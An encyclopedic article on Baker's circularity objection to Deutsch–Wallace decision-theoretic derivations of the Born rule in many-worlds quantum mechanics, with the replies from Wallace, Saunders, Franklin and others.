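# Baker's circularity objection to decision-theoretic derivations of the Born rule

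## What does the decision-theoretic derivation of the Born rule try to prove?

Baker's circularity objection is an argument by the philosopher David J. Baker about probability in the many-worlds (Everett) interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world, so its defenders have to explain why anyone should treat some outcomes as more probable than others. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational agent who accepts the interpretation has to bet exactly in line with the standard quantum probabilities, and the philosopher David Wallace has since reworked the argument several times. In *Measurement Outcomes and Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2006, in print 2007), Baker objected that the proof is circular, because nobody can pick out the branches without first treating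 some small parts of the quantum state as improbable. The dispute continues. Steeger and Read's *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms*, which cites work from as late as 2025, names Baker among the critics it aims to answer.

### One spin measurement

A measurement of an electron's spin along a vertical axis has two possible results, up and down. Before the measurement the electron may be in a superposition, a state that combines both:

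$$\sqrt{2/3}\,|\text{up}\rangle + \sqrt{1/3}\,|\text{down}\rangle$$

The numbers in front of the two terms are amplitudes, which are in general complex numbers. The squared size of an amplitude is the weight of its term, here 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result equals its weight, so a laboratory that measures 900 electrons in this state should record about 600 ups. Much of what follows depends on distinguishing weight from probability, because calling a quantity in the state a "weight" does not assume that it is a probability.

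In textbook quantum mechanics the Born rule comes with a special kind of change. Left alone, a state follows the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic and linear; on measurement, it jumps at random to one of its terms. Textbooks do not define precisely which processes count as measurements, as Mandolesi (2015), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, points out, and a measuring device consists of particles that ought to obey the Schrödinger equation themselves. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 to do without the jump. Linearity then settles what a device does with a superposed electron. If an up electron sends the device into the state "reads up", and a down electron sends it into "reads down", the electron above sends it into both:

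$$\sqrt{2/3}\,|\text{up}\rangle|\text{reads up}\rangle + \sqrt{1/3}\,|\text{down}\rangle|\text{reads down}\rangle$$

An observer who looks at the dial joins the superposition in the same way. There are now two versions of the observer, and each sees one definite reading and no sign of the other.

This theory contains no chance, which creates two problems. The conceptual problem, which Wallace calls the incoherence problem and Baker the coherence problem, is what probability could mean when the agent knows that both results will occur. The quantitative problem is why, supposing that talk of probability makes sense, the probabilities should equal the weights. Counting branches looks at least as natural, and would give each of the two results a probability of one half, but it doesn't fit the experiments. If physicists repeat the measurement many times, most of the resulting branches contain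 about as many ups as downs, whatever the amplitudes were, whereas real experiments with this state yield two ups for every down.

Everett tried to solve the quantitative problem by proving that the total weight of the branches with the wrong frequencies shrinks towards zero as the number of repetitions grows. This only helps someone who already has a reason to disregard branches of small weight, and the obvious reason is that small weight means small probability. Mandolesi calls this argument circular, so the worry about circularity is older than the dispute over Deutsch's proof. Deutsch's approach seemed to offer a way to avoid this circularity, because he meant to start from rational choice and the physics alone.

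The theorem itself addresses the quantitative problem, and the decision-theoretic approach has less to offer on the conceptual one. Wallace at first relied on an argument by Simon Saunders, another philosopher of physics, that someone about to split should expect to become one successor or the other and be uncertain which. Other Everettians reject this uncertainty and say the weights measure how much an agent should care about what happens on each branch.

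### Which parts of the state are branches?

Talking about "the branch where the device reads up" assumes a particular way of dividing the quantum state, and the mathematics allows infinitely many. A quantum state is a vector, which can be written as a sum of parts along any choice of axes. The final state above can be divided just as correctly into two parts in each of which the device is in a superposition of both readings, though nobody has ever observed a device in that condition. Everettians need a reason to count the parts with definite readings as branches and ignore the other divisions. This is the preferred basis problem. Everett himself could define branching only through measurements. Saunders (2021) remarks in *The Everett Interpretation* that a realist can hardly accept this, since it would mean that there was a single world until someone performed the first quantum experiment.

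Most Everettians now answer with decoherence. A pointer on the left of a dial scatters light and air molecules differently from a pointer on the right, so the surroundings very quickly record the pointer's position. Wallace (2007), in *The Quantum Measurement Problem*, describes this as the environment in effect measuring the pointer. The environment states for different positions become almost orthogonal, meaning almost perfectly distinguishable.

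Parts of a quantum state can recombine and interfere. Their amplitudes then add or cancel, so predicting what happens to one part requires taking the others into account. Once the surroundings hold a lasting record, recombination practically stops. Each part with a definite pointer position then evolves almost exactly as if the others were absent, and roughly by the laws of classical physics. A part in which the pointer is in two places has no such stability. Decoherence thus favours one family of divisions over the rest, and branches are the parts in that family.

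It does so only approximately. The environment states are almost but never exactly orthogonal, which leaves small cross terms in the state. The physics also doesn't fix how finely to divide the state into branches. Saunders observes that even opening the laboratory door involves countless branchings, through thermal fluctuations and the scattering of light, so the number of branches in which a device reads "up" has no definite value. Everettians use this second kind of vagueness, as the treatment of branch-counting below shows.

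### The theorem as Baker met it

Ordinary decision theory derives probabilities from preferences. If someone's preferences among bets satisfy certain axioms (for example, whoever prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c), then that person acts as if assigning a probability to each outcome and choosing the bet with the highest expected utility. The axioms don't determine what those probabilities are. Wallace (2009), *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, notes that an agent can give a fair-looking coin a 99 per cent chance of landing heads without violating any of them. Deutsch claimed that, for an agent in an Everettian world, the physics determines the probabilities.

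The bets in Wallace's argument are quantum games. *Everettian Rationality* (Wallace 2002, published in 2003), the shorter of the two versions that Baker cites, defines a game by the state of the system, the quantity to measure, and a payoff for each result. Someone prepares and measures the system, and the agent in each branch receives the payoff for the result recorded there. The value of the game is the amount of money the agent would accept in its place.

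Baker sorts the constraints on the agent's preferences into three groups. The first consists of axioms from decision theory, and Wallace's simplified proof uses two. Dominance is the principle that a game that pays at least as much as another on every result is worth at least as much. Additivity is the principle that two bets on the same measurement are together worth the sum of their separate values. Additivity is a strong assumption. Wallace concedes that an agent who obeyed it without limit would bet a house on a tiny chance of a large enough prize, so he restricts it to small stakes.

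The second constraint, physicality, requires the agent to value two games equally if they differ only in description. Suppose the experimenter relabels the dial so that the old "up" mark reads "down", and swaps the payoffs to match. This changes the description of the game but not the physical process.

Measurement neutrality, the third, covers the converse case, in which two different physical processes fit one description. If the state, the measured quantity and the payoffs agree, the agent must be indifferent to how the device works. This seemingly trivial condition rules out valuing bets by counting branches. Wallace imagines a device in which a spin-up result triggers a quantum random-number generator, producing a trillion up branches and one down branch. An agent who counts branches would pay a lot to bet on up with that device, which measurement neutrality forbids. In *Understanding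 Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, Greaves (2004) accepts that the proof is valid but treats the justification of measurement neutrality as the open question. Without one, she writes, the theorem is only "an interesting conditional with a dubious antecedent".

Given all three constraints, the value of a game has to be the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its weight. This result is the Deutsch–Wallace theorem, which Baker calls the Quantum Representation Theorem.

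The derivation also has a premise about the physical world. The longer version, *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* (Wallace 2002), states explicitly that decoherence defines a preferred basis, and that in this basis the universe is, to a very good approximation, "a branching system of approximately classical regions". The definition of a measurement also relies on this premise, because the states in which a device displays a result must belong to the decoherence basis.

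### What changed by 2012

Wallace gave the proof its most developed form in his 2012 book *The Emergent Multiverse*, after setting out the same approach in the 2009 preprint. Additivity and measurement neutrality are no longer among the axioms. The agent now ranks physical operations directly, and the assumptions fall into two classes. Richness axioms state which operations are available: the agent can hand out any reward, can create branches with any weights that sum to one, and can erase facts that do not affect the reward. Rationality axioms constrain the ranking. Four of these carry most of the argument:

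- Ordering: preferences are transitive and cover all the available operations.
- Diachronic consistency: if the agent's successors on every branch will prefer one continuation to another, the agent prefers it now.
- Branching indifference: extra branching that leaves everyone's reward unchanged makes no difference to the agent.
- State supervenience: preferences depend only on the physical state that an operation produces.

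The derivation also assumes continuity conditions and an axiom that the agent ignores microscopic detail. Saunders judges the decision theory considerably weaker than Deutsch's, and says that an explicit appeal to decoherence makes up the difference. That appeal enters in the set-up, where the agent's possible situations are "macrostates". Wallace states that decoherence largely determines which macrostates to use.

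### Two bets at equal weight

The core of the proof is a symmetry argument about two bets, A and B, on one spin measurement. Let up have amplitude $\alpha$ and down have amplitude $\beta$. Bet A pays a reward on up, and bet B pays the same reward on down. Wallace argues as follows.

1. After the measurement and the payment, the two bets have produced different states. On A the reward goes with up, on B with down.

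2. On every branch the agent's successor now erases the record of the result, for instance by throwing the electron away and keeping no note. Only the reward, or the lack of one, remains. Writing "blank" and "blank′" for what the erasure leaves behind, the states are

$$A:\quad \alpha\,|\text{blank}\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle + \beta\,|\text{blank}'\rangle|\text{no reward}\rangle$$

$$B:\quad \beta\,|\text{blank}\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle + \alpha\,|\text{blank}'\rangle|\text{no reward}\rangle$$

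3. If $\alpha = \beta$, these are one and the same state. By state supervenience the agent is indifferent between A followed by erasure and B followed by erasure.

4. The successors do not care whether the erasure happens. It leaves their rewards alone, and branching indifference covers any branching it may cause. By diachronic consistency, then, the agent values A exactly as much as A followed by erasure, and likewise for B. Since preferences are transitive, the agent is indifferent between A and B.

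An agent who is indifferent between a prize on up and the same prize on down treats the two results as equally probable. The four steps therefore derive equal betting odds from equal weights without mentioning probability. The argument needs the Everett interpretation because in a single world one bet wins and the other loses, and Wallace acknowledges in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* that it would then be absurd to be indifferent to which outcome actually occurs. Jansson objects to the third step in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*, arguing that state supervenience cannot be defended as a demand of rationality without already invoking probabilistic notions.

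### From one half to two thirds

A bet with unequal weights can be reduced to one with equal weights. In the opening example, the electron has weight 2/3 on up and 1/3 on down. Suppose a bet pays 30 on up and nothing on down, and the successor on the up branch measures a second particle whose two results have equal weight. This measurement doesn't affect the payoff, but it splits the up branch in two, and each half has amplitude $\sqrt{2/3}\times\sqrt{1/2}=\sqrt{1/3}$. The three branches now each have weight 1/3 and pay 30, 30 and 0. Branching indifference and diachronic consistency together imply that the split doesn't change what the bet is worth.

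The averaging argument in *Everettian Rationality* then gives the value of a bet. Three bets pay (30, 30, 0), (30, 0, 30) and (0, 30, 30) on three equally weighted branches. They differ only in which branch pays nothing, so they all have the same value. Someone who holds all three receives 60 on every branch, so by additivity each bet must be worth 20. The Born rule gives the same figure, 2/3 × 30. Other fractions work the same way with more branches. For irrational weights, Wallace bounds the value between those of bets with rational weights just above and just below.

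An agent who counts branches would price the bet at 15 before the second measurement and at 20 after it, and further splitting of the up branch would raise the price towards 30. Wallace argues that nobody could follow this policy in practice, because branching happens all the time and there is no definite number of branches.

The proof assumes branches before it uses any axioms, because the bet is described in terms of them. "Pays 30 on up" means that the agent receives 30 in every branch where the device reads up, so those branches must already exist. Steps 2 and 4 also assume branches, because the successors who erase the record or decline to care about it each live on one. The states above also contain two or three distinct terms and no cross terms. Wallace relies on decoherence for both the branches and the form of these states.

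Baker objects to this reliance and does not contest the decision-theoretic axioms. His objection is to what he calls the "Oxford reading of Everett", which combines a decoherence-based answer to the preferred basis problem with a decision-theoretic account of probability. He sets aside "many-minds" interpretations, which give minds a special role in explaining definite results and probabilities.

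## Why does Baker say the derivation is circular?

In reply to earlier critics, Wallace had claimed that the theorem's assumptions contain nothing about probability. Baker thinks the physical premise that decoherence defines a preferred basis does involve probability. To show this, Baker works through a standard model of decoherence and asks what entitles an Everettian to say that branches have formed in it.

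### One particle and N spins

The model, which follows a presentation by the physicist Wojciech Zurek, couples one particle to an environment of $N$ spins. The particle has two relevant states, $|s_1\rangle$ and $|s_2\rangle$, and starts in the superposition $A|s_1\rangle + B|s_2\rangle$. Spin number $k$ in the environment starts in $a_k|\uparrow\rangle + b_k|\downarrow\rangle$. The interaction never flips a spin. It only rotates the phases of the spin's two amplitudes, at a rate $g_k$, and the direction of rotation depends on whether the particle is in $s_1$ or $s_2$. After a time $t$ the whole system has reached the state

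$$A\,|s_1\rangle|e_1(t)\rangle + B\,|s_2\rangle|e_2(t)\rangle$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are states of the entire environment. How well the environment distinguishes $s_1$ from $s_2$ depends on the overlap $r(t) = \langle e_1(t)|e_2(t)\rangle$, which is 1 if the two environment states are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. Each spin contributes one factor to it:

$$r(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{N}\left(|a_k|^2 e^{-2ig_kt} + |b_k|^2 e^{2ig_kt}\right)$$

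Unless a spin started exactly up or exactly down, its factor has magnitude less than 1 at almost all times, so the product of many factors soon becomes tiny. The product grows again if the spins come back into phase, but with a large environment that takes an extremely long time.

Physicists usually describe the particle by itself, with a reduced density matrix, a table of numbers from which they calculate the results of experiments on the particle alone. They obtain it from the full state by the partial trace, an operation that removes the environment:

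$$\rho = \begin{pmatrix} |A|^2 & AB^*\,r^*(t) \\ A^*B\,r(t) & |B|^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the two weights. The off-diagonal entries produce interference, and they shrink as $r(t)$ does. Once they are negligible, the matrix looks just like that of a particle that is in either $s_1$ or $s_2$, with chances $|A|^2$ and $|B|^2$.

Baker asks what "negligible" means here, and puts the question in terms of the full state. Choose two environment states $f_1$ and $f_2$ that are exactly orthogonal and lie very close to $e_1$ and $e_2$. If the full state were $A|s_1\rangle|f_1\rangle + B|s_2\rangle|f_2\rangle$, nobody would dispute that it had two branches. But it never is exactly that. Written out in terms of $f_1$ and $f_2$, the actual state has four terms:

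$$A\langle f_1|e_1\rangle|s_1\rangle|f_1\rangle + A\langle f_2|e_1\rangle|s_1\rangle|f_2\rangle + B\langle f_1|e_2\rangle|s_2\rangle|f_1\rangle + B\langle f_2|e_2\rangle|s_2\rangle|f_2\rangle$$

The middle two are the cross terms, in which the particle is in one state while the environment carries, roughly, the record of the other. The Everettian needs a reason to leave them out.

Baker puts no numbers into the model, so the values here are invented for illustration. Let $|A|^2 = |B|^2 = 1/2$, and let the environment have 100 spins, each contributing a factor of 0.9. Then $r = 0.9^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{-5}$. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are placed symmetrically around $e_1$ and $e_2$, the cross terms have a joint weight of $r^2/4$, about $1.8\times10^{-10}$. But if each of the four terms counted equally, the cross terms would have a joint probability of 1/2. We can call them negligible only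 if we already know that weight is the quantity that matters and that a small weight matters little.

Dawid and Thébault (2015), in *Many worlds*, point out that physicists can't always drop small values. The time parameter was small in the early universe, for example, but physicists don't ignore that period. Whether a small number is negligible depends on how it affects measurement results, and they argue that the entries of a density matrix bear on those results through the Born rule. Van Heugten and Wolters (2016), in *Obituary for a Flea*, find the same difficulty outside Everett's theory, in theories on which the quantum state really does collapse. The collapsed state of a particle still has small tails spread throughout space, so one has to explain why the particle counts as being in one place.

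### Three ways to dismiss the cross terms

A believer in chancy collapse can say that low-weight events hardly ever happen. In an Everettian world they do happen, so the Everettian has to mean something else by "improbable". On the decision-theoretic approach, probability measures how much an agent cares about certain branches, or how strongly the agent believes in being on them. Baker can think of three ways to dismiss the cross terms in this sense:

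- B1: the state has four branches, and the two that consist of cross terms are improbable.
- B2: the state has two branches, each made up of a large part and a small cross term, and the small part is improbable.
- B3: the state has two branches, and because they lie close to the ideal ones in Hilbert space (the space of vectors that represent quantum states), they will look like branches that don't interfere.

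B1 is an odd claim for an Everettian, since it adds branches that decoherence was supposed to rule out. But Baker mainly objects to the order of justification. Probability is defined over branches, so a claim about improbable branches makes sense only once we have established which parts of the state are branches, and B1 was meant to establish that.

In B2, the improbable thing is part of a branch. Baker calls this a category error because, if probability is a measure over branches, the parts within a branch have no probability. Even if such a probability made sense, its value would still have to come from the theorem.

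Baker considers B3 the most promising because it doesn't mention probability. In the illustration, $e_1$ is about $1.3\times10^{-5}$ from $f_1$, on a scale where orthogonal states are about 1.4 apart. Baker argues that this short distance doesn't by itself show that the two states describe similar worlds, since physicists treat nearby states as similar only because they yield similar statistics. Without that connection to statistics, closeness is "a mere mathematical relation with no physical relevance".

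Baker illustrates this by supposing that low weight went with high probability. The first branch contains mostly $f_1$, with a trace of $f_2$. Interactions that amount to measurements happen constantly in nature, and on this supposition they would keep yielding $f_2$, so the branch would behave nothing like the ideal one. The supposition is bizarre, but the mathematics of distance doesn't rule it out. Baker concludes that B3 covertly relies on B1 or B2.

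Most of the argument depends on this step, since an Everettian might deny that similar behaviour must mean similar statistics. *Incoherent?* (2025) concedes that anyone who dismisses interference as improbable must first justify the Born rule, and defends an answer closest in spirit to B3.

### How the circle gets into the theorem

This problem for decoherence is also a problem for the theorem. Wallace attaches the payoffs of a quantum game to branches, so there can be no quantum games without branches.

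The calculation that priced the bet on spin-up at 20, for instance, left out the cross terms. That is harmless if they are improbable, but the Everettian relies on the Born rule to show that they are, and the calculation was supposed to establish the Born rule. Baker adds that if the theorem had instead shown that low weight implies high probability, the Everettian would have had to reject B1, B2 and B3, and with them the games used in the proof.

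Baker says the games require the Born rule "or some similar rule" that permits inferences from low weight to low probability. A different rule, such as one that made probability proportional to the square of the weight, would give even stronger grounds for ignoring the cross terms. So the theorem doesn't assume everything it proves, because its precise numbers still have to come from the symmetry argument and the axioms. But Wallace claimed that the derivation uses no assumption about probability, and if Baker is right about B3, it uses at least one.

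### Could continuity break the circle?

Baker looks for a weaker principle that would remove the cross terms without presupposing the theorem, and finds only one serious candidate, suggested by the philosopher of physics Wayne Myrvold. Myrvold starts from the uncontroversial claim that an event of zero weight has zero probability, because it occurs in no world. If small changes in a physical quantity make only small differences to probability, an event of almost zero weight should have a probability of almost zero.

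Continuity, as a purely mathematical condition, is too weak. Decoherence makes the weight of the cross terms small in a finite time but not zero, and a continuous function can rise very steeply near zero. If probability were proportional to the hundredth root of the weight, for example, the function would be continuous and give zero for zero, but the cross terms in the illustration above would receive a joint probability of about 44 per cent.

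Myrvold's more specific idea starts from the fact that experimenters can never prepare a quantum state exactly. If states that nobody can tell apart in the laboratory gave very different predictions, the theory would be useless, so in any acceptable theory probability has to vary smoothly on the scale that experimenters can measure and control. Baker grants that this "anthropocentric" version may well be strong enough to eliminate the cross terms, but denies that an Everettian is entitled to assume it.

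One reason is that the argument for zero weight doesn't extend to small weights. An event with zero weight doesn't happen, but an event with any other weight, however small, happens in some branches, and Baker sees no sense in saying that it "approximately" doesn't happen. The Everettian also can't appeal to the experimental success of quantum mechanics. That success shows that a satisfactory theory must have smoothly varying probabilities, but Baker is asking whether the Everettian version is a satisfactory theory. Baker's reply is fair against someone who claims to derive probability from nothing, but it has less force against someone who asks only for an assumption that every physicist already makes.

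### Accepting the circle

An Everettian could also admit the circularity but deny that it is harmful. If we assume the Born rule, decoherence identifies the branches, and the theorem then confirms that a rational agent on those branches should use the rule. On this approach, the rule is a principle of rationality and adds no further fact about the world. Someone who already follows the rule and can use it to show that following it is rational may have all the justification such a principle can get.

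Baker first gives what he calls an uncharitable reply, that an argument with its conclusion among its premises is hard to find convincing. He doesn't insist that all justification must rest on foundations, but he says people are rarely justified in adopting a circular set of beliefs when they hold none of them yet. The Everettian asks newcomers to adopt such a set.

The more careful reply returns to the two problems about probability, the conceptual and the quantitative. A probability measure needs a sample space, which is a set of possible outcomes. In statistical mechanics the outcomes are possible initial conditions, as they are in Bohmian mechanics, a rival theory in which particles follow definite paths. In a collapse theory they are the states that a measurement might produce. In each case one can specify the outcomes before assigning them probabilities. The Everettian's outcomes are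 branches, and Baker has argued that nobody can identify branches without a rule for dismissing low weights. Solving the conceptual problem therefore requires solving the quantitative one, which in turn requires a concept of probability.

This is why Baker thinks the circularity objection also applies to people who don't try to derive the Born rule. Hilary Greaves, in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, accepts it as "something of a primitive" that a rational Everettian acts as if the Born rule were true. On this view, the agent should care about future branches in proportion to their weight, and the theorem only illustrates that this attitude is coherent. Since Greaves doesn't offer the theorem as a proof, its premises can't beg the question. But her primitive is a principle about branches, and on Baker's account, saying what the branches are already requires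 a rule connecting weight with probability.

Greaves had noticed a closely related difficulty two years before Baker's preprint. In a footnote that credits Wallace with the observation, Greaves raises the possibility that interference is common between macroscopic branches of extremely low amplitude. If so, Greaves writes, Everettians need something like probability to justify neglecting those branches, and hence to support the decoherence-based answer to the preferred basis problem. Greaves counts this as one more reason why the interpretation needs probability, while Baker uses the same dependence as an objection.

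Baker doesn't claim to have ruled out every reply. An Everettian may reply that nobody was ever firmly committed to keeping the two problems apart, and that in quantum mechanics the concept of probability and the rule for assigning it have to be defined together. Baker says this would leave little to argue about, but he finds the consequence unacceptable and thinks it counts in favour of other interpretations.

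### Zeh, Zurek and Kent

Physicists working on decoherence had given similar warnings for years. Joos and Zeh, in *Emergence of Classical Properties*, remarked that the local density matrix presupposes the probabilistic interpretation of the quantum state. Zeh (1997), in *What Is Achieved by Decoherence?*, concluded that arguments about the probability interpretation shouldn't start from the density matrix, because the usual calculation relies on that interpretation. Zeh wrote this before Deutsch's proof existed.

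Zurek raised this point against Wallace in *Probabilities from Entanglement, Born's Rule from Envariance*. He wrote that decoherence "cannot be practiced without an independent prior derivation of Born's rule", so Wallace's arguments appear to be circular. His concern is the partial trace. Tracing out the environment has the form of an average over the environment's possible states, with the weights as the probabilities. *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2018) explains that the Born rule justifies treating the trace as an average and the resulting matrix as a mixture of definite alternatives.

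Zurek tried to avoid this circularity by setting aside density matrices and deriving the rule from "envariance", a symmetry of entangled states in which a change to one system can be undone by acting only on another. According to *Probabilities from envariance?*, his derivation is still circular because it tacitly relies on decoherence, and so uses the Born rule.

Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, credits Zurek and locates the circle in the definition of a classical world. On Wallace's picture, a branch is a part of the state in which quantities such as the density of matter approximately follow classical equations. On the standard account of such regularities, these quantities follow the equations with probability close to one, as calculated with the Born rule. Kent concludes that Wallace's argument yields the rule because it assumes it, though he concedes that it does so in an interesting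 and non-obvious way. He adds that if one may define worlds by assuming a probability rule, there could be other ways of defining them, containing other kinds of agents for whom a different rule is rational. The theorem would then not explain why people in this world should use the Born rule. This is also an objection to the holistic reply, since showing that one circular account is self-consistent doesn't show that no other would be.

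Dawid and Thébault treat the versions by Zurek, Baker and Kent as a single objection that the derivation requires agents with distinct outcomes to bet on, that such agents require decoherence, and that decoherence requires the Born rule. The summary is accurate, but Zurek's and Baker's versions need different answers. Zurek's applies even if the overlap $r(t)$ is exactly zero, because an Everettian must still explain why the diagonal entries of the density matrix describe alternatives with probabilities. Baker does not object in that case, because he accepts that a state without cross terms has branches. But his four terms appear in the full state before anyone takes a partial trace, so an Everettian who gives up density matrices can avoid Zurek's version and still has to explain why the cross terms can be ignored.

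## Can interference be neglected without assuming a probability rule?

Wallace addresses the circularity objection in *The Emergent Multiverse* with a short dialogue, which Dawid and Thébault reproduce. A sceptic complains, much as Baker does, that an error of small weight counts as small only if weight is already probability. Wallace answers that distance in Hilbert space is an objective feature of the physics, and that we can use it to tell whether a structure is really present in the state or is a "trick of the light" that disappears when the microphysics changes slightly. The sceptic asks what makes a change slight. Wallace replies that, under the dynamics, a small change in a system's energy levels or a small shift of a wavepacket (a localised wave that represents a particle) changes the state only slightly. On this view, distance is the natural measure of how much something has disturbed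 a state, whatever one thinks about probability.

This is a defence of B3, the answer that appeals to closeness, and the Schrödinger equation supports it up to a point. The equation preserves distances. If $U$ stands for the evolution over some period, then

$$\|U\psi - U\phi\| = \|\psi - \phi\|$$

In the numerical illustration above, the actual state lies about $1.3\times10^{-5}$ from an ideal state without cross terms. If both states evolve under the same equation, the distance between them never changes. An Everettian who replaces the actual state with the ideal one therefore makes an error that never grows, provided this distance is the right way to measure the error.

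But the equation is also linear:

$$U(\psi + \varepsilon\chi) = U\psi + \varepsilon\,U\chi$$

The evolution leaves the small factor $\varepsilon$ unchanged, so the small term goes through the same history as it would if $\varepsilon$ were 1. If $\chi$ contains people, they live the same lives. Everettians rely on this when they treat a branch of tiny weight as being as real as any other. So the small size of the cross terms can show at most that they make little difference to the rest of the state, not that nothing happens in them. When two terms evolve into the same configuration, their amplitudes add, and adding 0.00001 to an amplitude of 0.7 barely changes it. But in configurations where the large term has zero amplitude, the whole amplitude comes from the small term.

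Dawid and Thébault see two ways to read Wallace's reply. On the first, the dynamical features matter because they affect what experimenters observe. In standard quantum mechanics they do so through the Born rule, so the argument is circular again. On the second, a structure that survives small disturbances justifies neglecting small terms even if nobody can yet say how the structure relates to observation. Dawid and Thébault reject this because an approximation is only good or bad for a particular quantity. Someone who ignores the Sahara because it gets little rain may still estimate Algeria's population well, but will get its area badly wrong. Wallace's reply explains why physicists measure disturbance by distance in Hilbert space, but not why an observer should care about that distance.

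### Peaks in place of probabilities

Saunders grants that physicists usually describe decoherence in terms of probability, but denies that they have to. Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle, for example, define a "quasiclassical domain" as a set of histories whose probabilities peak on those that behave classically, and Kent cites this as a sign that the Born rule is assumed from the start. Saunders rewrites the definition so that the amplitudes peak on those histories. Ehrenfest's theorem, which shows that the expectation value of a particle's position follows a classical path under suitable conditions, can also be read without probability. An expectation value is normally the average result of many measurements, but if the wave function has one narrow peak, the same number gives the location of the peak.

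This rewording shows that a physicist can trace a classical path through the state before deciding what weight means. But even a narrow peak has tails, and saying that the particle is at the peak already ignores them.

To find out whether a small term affects a measurement, Saunders also suggests including the measuring device in the quantum state, as Everett did, and checking whether the pointer's position depends on that term. Pointers follow classical paths, so one can identify them without using probabilities. The test gives a clear result for the pointer in a large term, because deleting the cross terms doesn't move it. But the cross terms also contain pointers, whose positions disagree with the particle's state, and Baker asks why those can be ignored. Saunders adds, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, that experiments test a physical theory as a whole, so its parts need no separate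 justification. That is a good defence of a theory that already makes predictions, but Baker doubts that the Everettian theory makes any until it has a probability rule.

Saunders also argues against the rule under which small terms would matter most, which counts every branch equally, whatever its size. If the rule includes branches of zero amplitude, the count doesn't depend on the state at all. If it includes only branches with nonzero amplitude, the count jumps as soon as an amplitude becomes nonzero. In the illustration, the cross terms have a joint probability of zero when the environment states are exactly orthogonal, and of one half when they deviate at all from orthogonality. Nobody could then drop any term from any calculation. Decoherence theory consists of approximations, so the rule would destroy the branching structure it was supposed to count.

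For this reason, Saunders (2021), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, requires a counting rule to depend continuously on the state, and proposes one that does. His rule divides the state into branches of equal amplitude and counts them, much as the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann divided the possible states of a gas into cells of equal volume. The number of branches depends on how finely one divides the state, but the proportion with each outcome doesn't, and it agrees with the Born rule. For the electron in the opening example, two thirds of the branches are up branches. The cross terms in the illustration would make up about one in 5.7 billion branches.

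Continuity eliminates the old way of counting, but it allows other rules that would trouble an Everettian. The hundredth-root rule in the previous section, for example, varies continuously with the state, but it gave the cross terms a probability of about 44 per cent. Everett argued against such rules by showing that the Born rule is the only additive measure over orthogonal branches that depends only on amplitude and phase. A measure is additive if it assigns the whole the sum of what it assigns the parts. Baker could accept this result and still object that it is about measures over branches, so it can't help establish which parts of the state are branches.

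### Saturn's moon Hyperion

In *Incoherent?*, Alexander Franklin looks for evidence of decoherence that doesn't consist of probabilities at all. Franklin begins with a general account of how large-scale things emerge from small-scale ones, and illustrates it with a bouncing ball. The height of the next bounce depends on how the ball's particles are arranged. But someone who knows the height of the last bounce, and the law that connects one bounce to the next, learns almost nothing more from the particles. The last bounce "screens off" the details. If $A$ is the height of the next bounce, $B$ the height of the last one, and $L$ the arrangement of the particles, then

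$$P(A\mid L) > P(A) \quad\text{but}\quad P(A\mid B \text{ and } L) \approx P(A\mid B)$$

On this account, something emerges if it takes part in regularities that screen off the details and differ in form from the underlying laws. A branch emerges if its large-scale state screens off what happens on the other branches.

The definition contains both probabilities and an approximation sign, which is awkward for an argument meant to do without probability. Franklin's example of an exception is a microstate that lowers a system's entropy, and physicists normally disregard such microstates because they are improbable. For branches, Franklin needs a different reason to disregard the exceptions, and takes it from the dynamics.

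The physics comes from a computer model that Salman Habib, Kosuke Shizume and Zurek published in 1998. A particle moves in a landscape with two valleys while a periodic force pushes it back and forth, and under classical physics its motion is chaotic. The model follows the particle's Wigner function $f$, which represents a quantum state as a distribution over position $x$ and momentum $p$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t} = \underbrace{-\frac{p}{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\frac{\partial f}{\partial p}}_{\text{classical motion}} + \underbrace{L_q f}_{\text{interference}} + \underbrace{D\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial p^2}}_{\text{environment}}$$

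Here $m$ is the particle's mass, $V$ its potential energy, and $D$ the strength of the random jolts from the environment. Habib and his colleagues compared three solutions after eight periods of the driving force. With interference but no environment ($D=0$), the distribution's pattern differed greatly from the classical one. With interference and a weak environment ($D=0.025$), most of this pattern disappeared, and the result looked much like the third solution, which included the environment but not interference. Interference therefore generally affects the particle's motion, but has little effect once the environment has acted.

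Franklin also uses an example outside the computer, Saturn's moon Hyperion. Its motion is chaotic, and if nothing disturbed it, the quantum and classical descriptions of its orbit would differ radically in less than 20 years. Astronomers observe it behaving classically. The physicist Michael Berry calculated that sunlight alone would decohere it in about $10^{-53}$ seconds, though he warned against taking the exact figure seriously. Nathan Wiebe and Leslie Ballentine dispute this analysis. Franklin sides with Maximilian Schlosshauer, who argues that their objection depends on the ensemble interpretation, in which a quantum state describes only a collection of similar systems.

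The prediction that Hyperion will move chaotically and classically isn't probabilistic, and it would fail without decoherence. Franklin concludes that observation supports neglecting the interference terms because they barely affect how the rest of the state evolves, and that this requires no assumption that they are improbable.

Franklin agrees with Baker that dismissing interference as improbable would require first defending the Born rule, and that decision theory presupposes observers on separate branches. If decision theory supplied the only reason to ignore low-amplitude terms, the approach would be "pulling itself up by its bootstraps". Franklin also shares other philosophers' doubts about the decision-theoretic account of probability, and defends only the claim that classical worlds can emerge without a prior account of probability.

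An obvious objection is that the derivation uses averages and expectation values, which physicists calculate with the Born rule. Franklin replies that squared amplitudes can't be probabilities while interference is still going on. In the double-slit experiment, a particle's wave passes through two slits and produces bright and dark bands on a screen. The amplitudes from the two slits cancel at a dark band. If the squared amplitude at each slit were the probability that the particle had gone through it, opening the second slit could only raise the chance of the particle arriving there, but it lowers that chance to zero. The squared amplitudes must therefore have some other role at this stage. Franklin compares them to the masses used to calculate the ball's centre of mass, which are weights in an average and not probabilities. Physicists use the centre of mass because the ball's motion depends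 on it and the resulting predictions work.

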